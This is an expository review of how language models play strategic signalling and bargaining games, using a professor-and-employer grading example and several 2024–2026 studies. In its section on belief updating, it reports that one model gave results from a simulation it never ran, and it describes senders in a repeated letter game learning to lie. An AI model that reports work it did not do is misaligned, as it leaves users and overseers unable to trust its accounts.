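# Large language models as senders and receivers in strategic games: best responses and consistency across repeated runs

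## The games, the best response and what a repeated run measures

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Researchers also use them as players in games. In economics, a game is any situation in which what one party earns depends on what another party does. In many games, one player, the sender, knows something that matters to both players and sends a message about it to the other, the receiver, who reads the message and acts. In bargaining games, which are closely related, one player makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it.

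Games like these suit the study of language models because game theory often gives an exact answer. For a given set of payoffs, researchers can calculate which choice earns a player the most on average and compare it with the model's choice. But "the right choice" can mean different things, depending on what the other player does and who can make binding promises. A language model can also answer the same question differently when asked again, so a single game is weak evidence of how it plays.

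### The grading game

In an example game, a professor grades graduating students and an employer reads the grades. One third of the students are excellent and two thirds are weak. The employer knows these proportions, but only the professor can tell which students are excellent. The employer gains 1 by hiring an excellent student, loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and gets 0 if it doesn't hire. The professor gains 1 from any hire.

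The numbers come from Dughmi's survey *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* (2017), in which an academic adviser writes a letter to a company. *Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the version with a professor, and *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) uses it again as one of its two test settings. Because papers have used the example for years, their results are easy to compare, but the answer may well be in a model's training data.

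The student's quality is the state of the world, and the employer's starting probabilities, 1/3 and 2/3, are the prior. With only the prior, the employer's expected payoff from hiring a student is 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3, so the employer hires nobody and both players get 0. If the professor grades honestly, the employer hires exactly the excellent third, and each player's expected payoff is 1/3 per student.

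An honest sender leaves two thirds of the students without a job. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether the sender can do better against a receiver who knows exactly what the sender is doing. Often it can, if it can commit to a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. The sender has to choose the scheme before learning the state, announce it and stick to it. In their example, a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor picks an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, and a perfectly rational judge convicts 60 percent of the time.

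### Shading the grades

Suppose the professor praises every excellent student and praises each weak student with probability h. Of all students, 1/3 are excellent and get praise, 2h/3 are weak and get praise, and the rest are weak and get none. An employer who knows h and sees praise uses Bayes' rule, which divides the chance of "excellent, with praise" by the chance of praise overall:

P(excellent | praise) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 2h/3) = 1/(1 + 2h)

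This updated probability is the posterior. The student is weak with the remaining probability, 2h/(1 + 2h), so hiring after praise is worth

1/(1 + 2h) − 2h/(1 + 2h) = (1 − 2h)/(1 + 2h)

to the employer. That is positive as long as h is below 1/2, zero at 1/2 and negative above it. A student without praise is certainly weak, and the employer turns that student away whatever h is.

Up to h = 1/2, the employer does best by hiring only the students who are praised. The professor gets 1 for each student hired, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2h)/3. The employer gains 1/3 from the excellent students and loses 2h/3 on the weak ones, which leaves (1 − 2h)/3. More exaggeration therefore moves payoff from the employer to the professor, until at h = 1/2 the professor has 2/3 and the employer has nothing. Above h = 1/2, the employer hires nobody.

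| h | Posterior after praise | Employer's best response to praise | Professor expects | Employer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | hire | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | hire | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | indifferent | 2/3 if it hires | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | refuse | 0 | 0 |

A more elaborate scheme, such as one with five grades instead of two, couldn't get more than 2/3 of the students hired. The employer can refuse everyone and get 0, so a rational employer never accepts an expected loss and must hire at least as many excellent students as weak ones. Only a third of the students are excellent, so at most another third can be weak hires.

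Kamenica and Gentzkow reach the same number by a method that also works for other games. Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors a scheme produces average out to the prior. Here praise produces a posterior of 1/2 two thirds of the time and silence produces a posterior of 0 one third of the time, so the average is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, which is the prior. The professor's payoff, plotted against the employer's belief that the student is excellent, is a step function that equals 0 below a belief of 1/2 and 1 from there on. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this step function runs straight from 0 at belief 0 up to 1 at belief 1/2. Its height at the prior of 1/3 is 2/3. The height of this curve at the prior is always the most a committed sender can get.

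### Obedience, words and ties

The condition that held up to h = 1/2 is called obedience. It requires that, once the receiver works out what a recommendation implies about the state, no other action has a higher expected payoff. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, illustrate it with a government that wants a firm to invest. Investing costs the firm 1 in the bad state and earns it x in the good state, where x is less than 1 and the two states are equally likely. The firm follows the advice as long as the government's probability of recommending investment in the bad state is at most x times its probability of doing so in the good state. The government therefore does best by always recommending investment in the good state and recommending it with probability x in the bad state.

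Suppose the professor in the grading game praises excellent students with probability e and weak ones with probability w. Hiring after praise is obedient if e is at least 2w. Because this condition is linear in the probabilities, a standard linear program can find the best obedient scheme even in games with more states and actions, provided the list of states isn't too long. An experimenter can also test any scheme a model produces by putting its two probabilities into the inequality.

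This algebra does not depend on what the messages say. Dughmi stresses that a message has no meaning beyond the way the scheme uses it. A professor who announces the rule "I write *hopeless* for every excellent student and for half of the weak ones" has also found the optimum, but a scoring program that looks for h next to the word "excellent" would mark that answer wrong. Language models learn from ordinary usage, so they may read a grade by its dictionary meaning rather than by the announced scheme, and an experiment can test which they do.

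At exactly h = 1/2, the employer is indifferent between hiring and refusing. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender would like, and 1/2 is the optimum only under that assumption. Dughmi avoids the assumption by having the adviser recommend weak students with probability just under 0.5. The difference is trivial in theory but may matter against a live opponent. A professor at h = 1/2 relies on an indifferent employer choosing to hire for the entire expected payoff of 2/3, whereas a professor at h = 0.499 still expects 0.666 and gives the employer a gain from hiring of about 0.0007 per student.

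### When nothing binds the sender

Without commitment, the game becomes cheap talk. The professor looks at the student first and then writes whatever seems useful, without penalty, and the employer cannot check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) founded the theory of such games and showed that a sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey a coarse version of the truth.

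The professor's interests don't match the employer's closely enough for praise to be informative. Suppose the employer trusted the scheme with h = 1/2 and hired every student the professor praised. The professor would then get 1 for praising a weak student and 0 for staying silent, and so would praise every weak student instead of half of them. The employer expects this and ignores the praise. Economists call this outcome babbling, meaning that messages carry no information and the receiver acts on the prior. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory, points out that every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and that talk achieves nothing more when, for example, the sender always wants the same action.

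To prove this, suppose one grade led to a job more often than another. The professor would then always write that grade, so all the grades in use must lead to a job equally often. The employer's posteriors average out to 1/3, so at least one of those grades leaves it at 1/3 or below, where it refuses to hire. It must therefore refuse after all of them. Honest grading would leave both players better off than babbling, but it isn't an equilibrium without commitment, because the professor would always write the grade that leads to a job and the employer would have no reason to believe it.

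Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, found a general formula for the most a sender can get from cheap talk when its payoff doesn't depend on the state. For the professor, the formula gives 0, compared with 2/3 with commitment. Wolitzky calls this gap the value of commitment. The gap can be zero in other games, but it is never negative. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that the sender does at least as well under Bayesian persuasion as in any cheap-talk equilibrium, whatever the prior and the preferences.

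Dughmi gives two reasons why commitment may be realistic. A sender who plays the same game for a long time may want a reputation for credibility, and an automated sender can publish its source code for receivers to audit. Commitment is simpler in an experiment, because the experimenter's program can enforce it.

### Best response, equilibrium and the best commitment

Three standards for judging a player in these games are easy to confuse, and a model can meet one but fail another.

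A best response is the choice that earns a player the most against what a particular opponent does. The employer's best response to praise is to hire if h is 1/4 and to refuse if h is 3/4. A selfish professor's best response likewise depends on the employer. If the employer always hires after praise, the best response is h = 1, which earns the professor 1. If the employer insists on being two-thirds sure, it is h = 1/4, which earns 1/2, while the textbook answer of h = 1/2 would earn nothing. Lin and colleagues also describe a receiver who follows advice only if its own expected payoff is at least the sender's. In the grading game that happens only at h = 0, so a selfish professor's best response to such an employer is to be completely honest.

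An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each a best response to the other. In the cheap-talk game, "praise everyone, hire nobody" is one. With commitment, an honest professor and a prickly employer, who would refuse to hire after any exaggeration, are also in equilibrium. Kamenica and Gentzkow rule this pair out by using a stricter notion, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the receiver to play a best response to every scheme the sender could announce, not only the one it chooses. After hearing h = 1/4, the employer would lose 1/6 by refusing, so its threat isn't credible in a game played once. Lin and colleagues argue that such a refusal can be rational in a long relationship, because it pushes the sender to reveal more later.

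The best scheme for the professor to commit to is h = 1/2, provided the employer hears the scheme and responds to it. If the employer simply hires everyone with praise, the professor's best response is h = 1, which is why the h = 1/2 scheme fails when the professor can't commit. It would therefore be a mistake to score a cheap-talk sender against h = 1/2, or to fault a committed sender for departing from babbling. The rules must specify who moves when, who knows what, and who the opponent is before we can call a model's choice correct or incorrect.

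### Regret

Regret is the expected payoff that a player loses by not playing a best response, so it measures the size of the loss, which marking choices as right or wrong does not. Against a rational employer who breaks ties in the professor's favour, the best available payoff is 2/3, so an honest professor has a regret of 1/3. A professor who chooses h = 0.49 expects 0.66 and has a regret of less than 0.007, while one who chooses h = 0.51 gets nothing and has a regret of 0.667, a hundred times as much for an error of the same size. An experiment that reports only how far models' choices are from 1/2 will miss this difference.

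The employer's loss from a mistake, by contrast, changes gradually with h. Refusing to act on praise lowers the employer's payoff by less than 0.007 when h = 0.49, but by 1/3 when the professor is fully honest. Counting correct decisions gives these two mistakes the same weight.

Regret compares expected payoffs, so luck does not affect it. With h = 1/4, one in three praised students is weak, but an employer who hires all of them has still made no error. Calculating regret requires knowing how the opponent responds. When a second language model plays the employer, the researcher has to estimate that model's responses or measure regret against an idealized employer who may not resemble it.

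### The same payoffs as an offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, such as 100 coins, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about coins prefers one coin to none, so the proposer offers one and keeps 99. (A demand for all 100 would leave the responder indifferent, as in the tie at h = 1/2.) People are less willing to accept such a small share. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by the economist Werner Güth and co-workers in which ideas about fair division seriously weakened the proposer's position. A language model that refuses a single coin might therefore be reproducing this human behavior rather than making an arithmetic error.

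The grading game has the same structure. The professor announces an h between 0 and 1/2, which in effect proposes a payoff of (1 + 2h)/3 for the professor and (1 − 2h)/3 for the employer. These payoffs always add up to 2/3, so h only affects how that sum is divided. An employer who follows the grades accepts the division. An employer who ignores them relies on the prior and hires nobody, so both get 0, just as after a refusal. In bargaining theory, this outcome is called the disagreement point.

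Lin and colleagues tested language models on both versions, the grades and the bare offer, which has identical payoffs but no students. The offer doesn't require updating beliefs, so a model that handles it but mishandles the grades probably got the posterior wrong, though the longer story and the extra rules could also have caused the failure.

In the alternating-offer bargaining game, which Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, a responder who refuses an offer makes the next proposal, and each delay multiplies the prize's value by a discount factor δ, which is below 1. Suppose the proposer in any round can secure a share x. A responder who refuses can get x in the next round, which is worth δx now, so the current proposer has to offer δx and keeps 1 − δx. Setting x = 1 − δx gives x = 1/(1 + δ), which is about 0.53 when δ is 0.9 and 2/3 when δ is 0.5. As the players become more patient, δ approaches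 1 and the split approaches half and half. In theory, they agree in the first round because both can work out this split in advance.

### Getting a language model to play

The experimenter writes the game into a prompt, the text to which the model replies. Lin and colleagues begin theirs with the sentence "You are a self-interested rational player" and explain that such a player takes any improvement in expected payoff, however small. The prompt then gives the prior, the payoffs, the order of moves and the model's own role. In the purely mathematical version, it also writes out both players' expected payoffs as sums, so the model has to maximize them but not set them up. The reply must follow a fixed template with a short analysis and a decision. The sender's decision is a pair of numbers, the probability of one particular signal in each state. A program copies this pair into the receiver's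 prompt, then reads the receiver's probability of acting after each signal from its reply. According to the prompt, a simulation then plays out these rules with no new decisions, so the software enforces commitment.

All of this gives the model an objective. An experiment with such a prompt measures whether the model can find the selfish optimum when asked to, not how selfishly it would behave without the instruction.

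Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use a looser setup. When they train a model as a sender, its prompt contains the prior, the payoffs, the possible actions and the actual state. The model writes a free-form message, a second model answers in words, and a program sorts the answer into one of a fixed list of actions. Cheng and You build on Bayesian persuasion, but their sender writes after learning the state, as in cheap talk. The receiver's prompt also contains no scheme from which to compute a posterior.

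Identical prompts can produce different replies because the models generate text by sampling. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them and appends it to the text. Before converting the scores, the software divides them by a setting called temperature, so a higher temperature makes the draw more random. Between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the higher-scoring one 73 percent of the time at temperature 1, 88 percent at 0.5 and 62 percent at 2. At temperature 0 it always takes the top token, though small rounding differences between computations can still change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first. One different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Reasoning models, which work through a long chain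 of intermediate steps before answering, have many more places where this could happen, but also more chances to correct a mistake.

Researchers repeat each game. A setting is a version of the game with fixed rules, payoffs and prompt. A run is one complete, independent play of a setting, and a round is one step within a run, such as a single offer in a longer negotiation. Lin and colleagues made 12 runs of each setting. They explain that access to the models was expensive and that language models mostly give consistent answers to the same problem.

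Twelve runs can reveal a model whose choices vary a lot, but they can miss rare errors. A model that makes the wrong choice one time in ten has a 28 percent chance of completing 12 runs without a mistake. For a model that is wrong one time in five, the chance is about 7 percent.

Consistent answers can also be wrong. A professor who answers h = 0.6 in every run never places a student with a rational employer. A mean answer can look optimal even when the average payoff is low. If a model answers 0.45 in half of its runs and 0.55 in the other half, its mean is exactly 1/2, the textbook optimum. But its expected payoff is 0.63 in the runs at 0.45 and zero in the rest, which averages to about 0.32, slightly less than the model would earn by being honest.

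How to interpret the variation also depends on the prompt. If the model has to state h, a settled strategy should produce the same number each time, and variation between runs is noise. If the model is shown one weak student and has to give a grade, a model playing the professor with the h = 1/2 scheme should vary its answer between runs, praising the student about half the time. This variation is part of the strategy, which game theorists would call a mixed strategy. The only way to learn the model's h is then to run the same prompt many times and count how often it praises the student.

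## Senders that commit to a signalling scheme

In the grading game, a professor who can commit does best by praising every excellent student and just under half of the weak ones. Lin and colleagues had five language models play persuasion and bargaining games in 87 settings to see whether the models would find this scheme. Other researchers have let the sender write a letter or a speech instead of naming two probabilities, which is closer to ordinary persuasion but much harder to score.

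### Five models in 87 settings

Of the 87 settings, 72 are bargaining games and 15 are persuasion games. Each game appears both as a bare mathematical problem and as a story about coins, students or a sale. The settings also vary in whether the players might meet again, whether a refusal leads to another round, and whether the same player always makes the proposal. The same model played both sender and receiver in every game. Running each setting 12 times cost Lin and colleagues about $269 in model access.

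In some persuasion settings, a coin flip can make the receiver the proposer. The receiver then names a scheme and promises to ignore the grades unless the sender commits to one that is worth at least as much to the receiver. The prompt also describes the receiver's two obvious strategies, ignoring the sender or computing the posterior and playing a best response to it. With these strategies and the payoff formulas supplied, the model has less to work out, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of reasoning.

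Of the settings, 62 have a theoretical solution. For these, Lin and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the theoretical payoff of the player who made the last proposal and the payoff that player actually got. This statistic is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. The correlation was 0.89 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models. It was much lower for the three chat models, at 0.49 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.28 for GPT-4o mini. All five models date from 2025 or earlier.

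### One run in detail

Lin and colleagues print the full log of one run in which o3 plays the sender in the abstract version of the grading game. o3 first derived the obedience condition. It then set the probability of the favorable signal to 1 in the good state and 0.499 in the bad state, just under the limit set by that condition, and gave its expected payoff as 0.666.

The receiver used these two numbers to calculate what each signal implied. It chose to act only after the favorable signal, for an expected gain of 0.00067. The written analyses contain two small errors, neither of which affected a decision. The sender put the receiver's gain at 0.0013, about twice the true figure, and the receiver calculated its posterior as 0.50025 instead of 0.5005.

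This would be perfect play in the one-shot game, but in this run the players took turns proposing. If the receiver had refused, it would have had a 0.9 chance of making the next proposal. It could then have demanded complete honesty, which gives each player 1/3. The sender would have had reason to agree, because holding out for another turn was worth slightly less. Refusing was therefore worth about 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 to the receiver, but it accepted 0.00067.

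A sender who expected the receiver to work this out would have offered 0.30 straight away, by choosing h = 0.05, and kept 0.37. But h = 0.499 was an excellent choice against the receiver this sender actually faced. In the log, the sender solved the one-shot problem and ignored the rest of the game, and the receiver did not punish it for doing so.

### What the correlation can support

The correlation of 0.89 is weaker evidence that o3 is a good sender than it sounds, because 56 of the 62 settings behind it are bargaining games and only six involve persuasion. The correlation is undefined for the persuasion settings alone, since the predicted payoff is 2/3 in all six and a correlation needs predictions that vary.

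The bargaining predictions don't vary much either. In 54 of the 62 settings, theory predicts that the proposer takes everything the rules allow. The other eight are bargaining games with alternating roles. A hypothetical player that always demanded the maximum, and always got it, would ignore most of the game but still have a correlation of about 0.73 with the theory. That is higher than the correlation for any of the chat models and much of the way to o3's 0.89.

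Correlation also doesn't measure how close a sender's payoffs are to the predicted ones. A sender that earned exactly half of the predicted payoff in every setting would still have a correlation of 1. The payoffs themselves are more informative, and Lin and colleagues tabulate them for o3.

o3 made no mistakes in the one-shot bargaining games where the players knew they would never meet again. All 192 runs ended in agreement, and the proposer took the whole prize, to two decimal places. In three persuasion settings, the players also knew they would never meet again, and the sender always proposed. The sender's average payoff was 0.61 in the abstract version and 0.55 in both the grading and the sales versions, compared with a predicted 0.67. Failures to agree account for almost the entire gap. The players agreed in 31 of the 36 runs, and in those the sender got about 2/3, so o3 nearly always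 chose an h close to 1/2 when the players agreed. We can't tell from the averages whether the sender or the receiver was at fault in the other five runs. The receiver would have been indifferent if the sender chose exactly 1/2, but would have made a mistake by refusing at 0.499.

Some of the other results counted as errors may not be errors. When the prompt for a one-shot bargaining game mentioned that the players might meet again in the same roles, o3 refused offers in 46 of 192 runs. Lin and colleagues score these refusals as departures from theory, although they defend refusals in long relationships. In three of the six persuasion settings, a coin flip decides who proposes. A receiver can never earn more than 1/3 in this game, so the predicted payoff of 2/3 is impossible whenever the receiver wins the flip. The average payoffs in those settings, between 0.39 and 0.53, are therefore not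 very surprising.

The correlation thus understates o3's performance in some cases and overstates it in others. The few settings in which o3 always proposed a scheme are better evidence of how well it plays the sender, and it found a nearly optimal scheme in most of those runs.

### Persuasion with alternating roles

The validation was meant to prepare a test of a hypothesis. Lin and colleagues expected long-term persuasion to work like long-term bargaining. A sender who always proposes should take everything, and players who alternate should end up with equal shares of 1/3. For o3, the average payoffs of the last proposer were:

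| Version | Roles alternate (predicted 0.33) | Sender always proposes (predicted 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Grading students | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Selling products | 0.36 | 0.66 |

The correlation with the hypothesis is 0.94 for o3 and 0.93 for DeepSeek-R1, but each figure is based on only six data points, one per setting, and two predicted values. The correlation therefore measures how much the two columns differ relative to the variation within them. If every payoff in the first column had been 0.60 and every payoff in the second 0.66, the correlation would have been exactly 1, although 0.60 is far from an equal share.

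The second column supports the hypothesis well, but the first is less convincing. In the matching abstract bargaining game, the last proposer got 0.40 on average, against 0.49 in persuasion. Lin and colleagues explain that 10 of 12 runs ended near 0.33 and two at 0.66. This averages 0.39, which fits the bargaining result. About half of the persuasion runs would have to end near 0.66 to average 0.49.

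One explanation is that each player took the most it could whenever it was the proposer. The most a sender could take was 0.666, as in the printed log. The most a receiver could take was 1/3, which is also the equal share, so these averages don't distinguish a greedy receiver from a fair-minded one. The sales version, with an average of 0.36, fits this explanation much better than the abstract and grading versions, which fit it badly.

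In bargaining, o3 sometimes came closer to the exact solution than the prediction did. When the prize was 2/3 and the story involved coins or a seller's offer, the last proposer got 0.35 in every run, to two decimal places. With a 10 percent chance that the game stops after each round, Rubinstein's formula gives the proposer a share of 1/(1 + 0.9), or 0.351 when the prize is 2/3. The predicted 1/3 holds only in the limit of perfectly patient players. But when the prize was 1, the last proposer averaged between 0.37 and 0.40, well below half, and the formula does not explain why the proposer would give away so much.

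### Letters instead of probabilities

A sender who writes a letter doesn't state an h, so a researcher has to estimate it from many letters. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, as both sender and receiver. The games involved a recommendation letter, Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, and police announcing which stretches of road they will patrol.

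A search program helped the model find a better scheme by looking for instructions about writing style, such as "tone: positive", that would raise the sender's payoff. It began with one instruction for each player, estimated the payoffs for every pairing and used them to calculate how often each player should use each instruction. It then asked a language model for a new instruction that would do well against the opponent's current mix, added it to the list and repeated the process until it found no new instruction for either player. To imitate commitment, the program copied the sender's chosen instructions into the receiver's prompt. It also lowered the sender's score for recommendations that the receiver would do better to disobey.

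In the version that allows a comparison with theory, a language model rated how strongly each letter supported the student, and the program rounded the rating to "recommend" or "don't recommend". The optimal rate of false recommendations is 1/2 for weak students and 3/7 for innocent defendants. Li and colleagues report that, averaged over 20 repetitions of the search, their method reproduced the known solutions. They also measured exploitability, the amount the players could still gain by switching to best responses, which fell to about 0.1 after ten rounds of search. For comparison, the most a professor can earn in the letter game is 0.67. True exploitability may be higher, because the program could only search for best responses among instructions it had tried.

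When the letters kept their full wording, the program performed slightly worse than it did with rounded letters. The rounded-letter result served as the benchmark because the methods that calculate the optimum can't handle free text. Li and colleagues also tested a game in which the sender and receiver meet repeatedly. The sender began fairly honest, learned to lie, and settled on a low rate of lying after the receiver retaliated. This is plausible bargaining behaviour, but no formula gives the optimum for this game, so the result can't be scored against it.

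When Li and colleagues removed the commitment step, the rate of lying barely changed. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts that a rational employer should ignore the letters if the sender has made no commitment. They suggest that the sender's need for a credible reputation took the place of commitment. It is also possible that the receiver never made much use of the announced scheme and responded to the wording of the letters all along.

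Safety training also made it hard for the standard Llama model to hide or blur information, so Li and colleagues added a step in which a language model judged how well each letter did this and the sender revised it. They also tried a version of Llama without safety training. Its honesty no longer fluctuated during the search, but it didn't always describe strong students truthfully, which the optimal scheme requires. A tendency towards honesty therefore helps the sender when the student is strong but hinders it when the student is weak.

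### Explaining the scheme in conversation

He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used no commitment device in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*. Their sender describes its own scheme in the message, for example by admitting that it would probably mislead the listener if the product were bad. Nothing forces the sender to follow that scheme, so by the standard theory this is cheap talk. They concede that perfect credibility is impossible here, but argue that a partial admission of dishonesty is more believable than a claim of complete honesty.

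In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbor Bob, a traditional farmer, to try vertical farming. The method succeeds with probability 0.8. Bob gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails. With no further information, he expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so he refuses. Suppose Alice always recommends the method when it would succeed and recommends it with probability λ when it would fail. Following her advice is then worth 0.8 − λ to Bob, averaged over all cases, so he should follow it as long as λ is at most 0.8.

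He and colleagues derive the general formula for this limit but don't score any sender against it. In the version where the sender sees the numbers, the scenario already includes a scheme, which sets λ to 0.3 instead of 0.8 for Alice. The prompt also contains the solved recommendation-letter example and an instruction for the sender to use its optimal strategy. The sender only has to present a given scheme persuasively, which is a different skill from designing one.

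Each score is the share of 100 scenarios in which the listener accepts, averaged over five listener models. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 98 percent when it showed its calculations and 83 percent when it put the same logic in everyday language. Without a scheme, it scored 58 percent with a simple appeal and 56 percent with classical rhetoric. When showing calculations, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B improved from 51 to 95 percent after training on about 1,700 of DeepSeek-V3.1's successful attempts. All of these comparisons are between senders.

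The highest rates are suspicious for another reason. If Alice followed a scheme with λ = 0.3, she would recommend vertical farming in 86 percent of cases, and a rational Bob would accept only in those cases. Even the best scheme would persuade him only 96 percent of the time, though these limits differ between scenarios. The printed prompts never tell the sender which state is true, so the listeners apparently accepted because they had heard a scheme explained, without receiving a signal drawn from it.

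He and colleagues tested whether the content of the calculations mattered, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as both sender and listener. Listeners who had been taught about Bayesian persuasion accepted in 80 percent of scenarios when the calculations were correct, 56 percent when they were incorrect, and 75 percent when they looked similar but had nothing to do with the decision. With 100 scenarios for each figure, the five-point difference between correct and irrelevant calculations could easily be chance. He and colleagues accept that most of the advantage may come from numbers seeming authoritative, with a smaller part due to correct Bayesian reasoning.

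A further test gives more support to the reasoning. When the listener's possible loss was 1.5 times as large, senders who showed their calculations still succeeded 90 percent of the time. When the loss was tripled, the rate fell to 31 percent. In Bob's case, a scheme with λ = 0.3 stops being worth following once the loss is about 2.7 times the original, so the success rate drops roughly where it should. But an optimizing sender facing the tripled loss would have lowered λ to about 0.27 and kept Bob's agreement.

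### Opinions on a seven-point scale

Cheng and You move furthest from the original theory. They took claims from online debates and other collections of arguments and had a sender argue for each one. The receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, gave its opinion on a scale from 1, "strongly oppose", to 7, "strongly support". The persuasion gain is the rise in this score. Across 475 test cases, the averages were:

| Sender | Gain after one message | Gain after three rounds |
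|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The stronger models clearly persuade more, at least over several rounds. Cheng and You define the largest gain an ideal sender could achieve but report no value for it, so the table only ranks senders against each other. For a typical debate claim, it would be hard to identify the possible states, let alone their probabilities.

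The sender's average gain still has a rough upper bound. Suppose the receiver has a best estimate of where it ought to stand on the scale and reports the nearest whole number. If the receiver is well calibrated, its later estimates must average out to its first one, like the posteriors in the grading game. Rounding can raise the later score and lower the earlier one by at most half a point each, so no sender could gain more than one point on average.

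DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27. A receiver with a different rule for choosing its answer could allow larger gains, so this result doesn't prove that Llama-3.1-8B was irrational, but it suggests that a high score may reflect a gullible receiver as much as a skilful sender. Cheng and You offer some contrary evidence from a study with 45 people, in which the annotators' judgments indicated that the receiver changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. The gains also tended to be larger when the receiver started out with medium to high confidence in the claim, which Cheng and You interpret as matching the theory's prediction that persuasion works best on undecided people.

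A smaller sender, Llama-3.2-3B, was then trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. The reward was the persuasion gain, and the training set had about 2,700 examples. The model's average gain after three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 against the receiver used in training. The new gain is between those of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in the table, and far below DeepSeek-R1's.

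The improvement carried over to receivers not used in training. With the better of two training methods for each receiver, the sender's three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 against Mistral-7B and from 0.80 to 0.87 against Qwen2.5-7B. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than training. Even before training, the 3B sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.34 points, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

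## Receivers: updating beliefs and acting on them

A signalling scheme benefits the sender only if the receiver responds to it. The receiver first works out from the message how likely each state is, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those probabilities. A model can get one step wrong and the other right, and its final decision often doesn't show which step went wrong.

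### Wrong beliefs and right actions

If h is 1/4, a praised student is excellent with probability 2/3. An employer who miscalculates this as 0.55 or 0.9 still hires and loses nothing by the error. The same is true of a gullible employer who ignores the scheme and believes all praise. The gullible employer makes a bad hiring decision only when h is above 1/2. At h = 3/4, for example, the true posterior is 2/5, and the employer loses 1/5 on average per praised student hired. If senders in an experiment always keep h just below 1/2, researchers therefore can't distinguish careful receivers from gullible ones.

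A receiver can also fail at the second step, acting on its beliefs. In a game played once, the employer that refuses to hire after any exaggeration makes a mistake even if it has calculated the posterior correctly.

Close to the threshold, a tiny error in the first step can change the action. *Computational Aspects of Bayesian Persuasion under Approximate Best Response* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) retells the grading game as a sale of apples, with the seller at h = 0.499. The buyer stops buying if it puts the prior at 0.32 instead of 1/3, if it values a good apple at 0.98 instead of 1, or if the randomizing device makes the seller praise bad apples with probability 0.501 instead of 0.499. Each refusal looks irrational to the seller, although the buyer may have played an exact best response to slightly different numbers.

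### Stated probabilities against Bayes' rule

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tests the first step, updating beliefs, without a strategic sender. It uses ProteinWorld, a set of invented sciences in which a model must identify a protein from experimental results. The prompt contains the prior over eight proteins, every probability needed to interpret a result, and the results so far. The model replies with a probability for each protein. This is the employer's calculation with eight states instead of two and up to six signals instead of one. The names and numbers are new, so a model can't remember the answer.

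Five open models (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B and two versions of Gemma 4) answered without reasoning first, and after a few experiments their probabilities were all far from the exact posterior. They ended up giving the true protein a probability over 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program did. Part of that gap may come from poor choices of experiment, since each model also decided what to test next. The newer models often ranked the right protein first but gave it too much or too little probability. An employer who makes this kind of error can still make the right decision when the posterior is well away from 1/2.

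Turning on reasoning removed most of the error. Qwen-3.6 and the two Gemma models then came close to the exact posterior regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and the larger Gemma was as successful as the Bayesian program throughout. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In a harder version, where no formula gives the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the necessary method but reported results from a simulation it had never run. When Filbry and colleagues let it execute Python code, it wrote the simulation and nearly matched the exact answer.

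Computing the posterior in the grading game takes only one division, so a current reasoning model that reads the scheme should have little trouble with it. But a model whose beliefs are accurate on average can still choose the wrong action when the posterior is near the threshold. Filbry and colleagues measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ more. An employer who believes the probability is 0.9 when it is 2/3 has a divergence of 0.20 but acts correctly, while one who believes it is 0.4995 when it is 0.5005 has a divergence of about 0.000002 but wrongly turns everyone away.

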